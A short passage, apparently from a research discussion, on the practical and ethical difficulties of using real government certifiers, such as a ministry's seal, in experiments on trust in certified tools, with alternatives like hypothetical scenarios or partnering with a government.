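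Using real certifiers would be harder. Researchers can't ethically put a ministry's seal on a bad tool without the ministry's permission, and a ministry that people consider corrupt is unlikely to give it. They could instead ask participants to imagine that the ministry had certified the tool, though this would be less realistic. They could also work with a government that was already about to introduce a certificate and was willing to let engineers retest the tools.
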